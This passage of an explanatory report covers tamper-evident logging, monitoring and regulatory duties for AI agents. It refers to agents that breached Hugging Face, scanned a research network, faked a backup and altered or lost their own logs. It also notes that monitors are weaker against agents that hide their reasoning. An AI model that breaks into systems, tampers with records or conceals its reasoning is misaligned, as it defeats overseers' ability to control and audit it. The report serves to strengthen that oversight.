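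OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It claims that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight and gave no false-alarm rate. The claim is plausible because the agents described their plans openly, but the monitor would be weaker against agents that hid their reasoning. Staff also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

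One public critic of the July investigation has proposed changes to how an agent's actions are recorded. The tool executor would run outside the agent's control and sign an entry for every call with a key the agent could not obtain. The entries would form a time-stamped hash chain. Later break-ins could not alter earlier entries, and a container reset could no longer delete part of the history. Any machine that receives model weights or credentials would also have to prove what software it was running (remote attestation).

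The second change would have helped most with the records lost to resets in July. Signatures would make it harder to invent an entry afterwards, but an executor can still correctly sign a false reply from a container that the agent has taken over.

Attestation has a similar limit. *AI Identity* (2026) describes hardware that isolates a running program and attests to its code, and other hardware that records how a machine started and was configured. Either could reveal that the executor was replaced, if the check covers the executor and happens at the right time. But an agent may take control of a machine after it has started correctly, and the start-up report would still be valid.

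*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign a receipt for it. Neither the agent nor its operator could then forge the receipt, even with full control of the agent's machine. This would work for the shop's payments or emails if the other companies cooperate. It would not cover a file deleted locally. Receipts from a service that the agent has broken into may also be unreliable.

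### Cost, privacy and retention

A second record takes little computing time or storage. The kernel-based systems slowed agents by less than 10%. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, although their version of it used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Entries in the Agent Flight Recorder are roughly 500 bytes each, so a million a day would take up about 90 gigabytes over six months. Linking the entries is harder, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies links between actions and their sources as the most resource-intensive part of an audit log to record and search at scale.

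Privacy is a bigger obstacle. AgentSight reads prompts and replies in plain text, so its records can contain customers' addresses, passwords or company secrets. An intruder who could not read the encrypted traffic might steal this information from the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests encrypting selected fields, limiting access by purpose and managing how long data is kept, but acknowledges that logs shared between organisations need further work.

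The shop could keep times, destinations, amounts of data and hashes for a year, and delete the full text after a few weeks unless an incident occurs. The smaller record would still have exposed the false backup. But it might not show why the deployer deleted the table, and the planted text that misled an agent could be gone before anyone looked for it.

### Duties to keep logs and duties to protect them

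A company can keep every log for years and still let its agents edit them. The main rules treat keeping logs very differently from protecting them.

| Rule | Keeping logs | Protecting logs | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, AU-5 | Alert staff when logging fails and take a chosen action | Only indirectly, by limiting unnoticed gaps | US federal agencies; others by choice or contract |
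| NIST SP 800-53, AU-9 | Not its subject | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | No specific duty | Providers of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Keep logs under the provider's control for at least six months | No specific duty | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Keep logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | No specific duty | Organisations that use high-risk systems |
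| 2026 Singapore Consensus, companion report | Record inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning | Make logs tamper-evident and protect them | Nobody; it is advice |

NIST, the US standards agency, wrote SP 800-53 for computer systems in general. AU-5 lets the operator choose what happens when logging fails, such as shutting down the system or overwriting old entries. Of the entries in the table, AU-9 most clearly requires operators to protect logs. For the most sensitive systems, NIST's standard selection of controls also includes storing logs on a physically separate system and protecting them cryptographically. But AU-9 prohibits *unauthorised* changes, and a company that gives an agent administrator rights may have authorised more than it intended.

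The EU's rules apply only to AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. None of the three logging duties in the table therefore applies yet.

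Zhao observes that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records, or whose, would settle a claim about an agent. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, including resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. A regulator might read this requirement as covering the log, but its wording fits poorly when the system's own agent tampers with the log.

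The companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This overstates Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logs but not tamper-evident ones.

None of the provisions in the table requires a second, independent record of the same action, which investigators need when an output was false before it reached the logger. Another NIST control, AU-6, comes closer because one of its additions calls for organisations to analyse and correlate records from different stores, but those records need not come from different people or machines.
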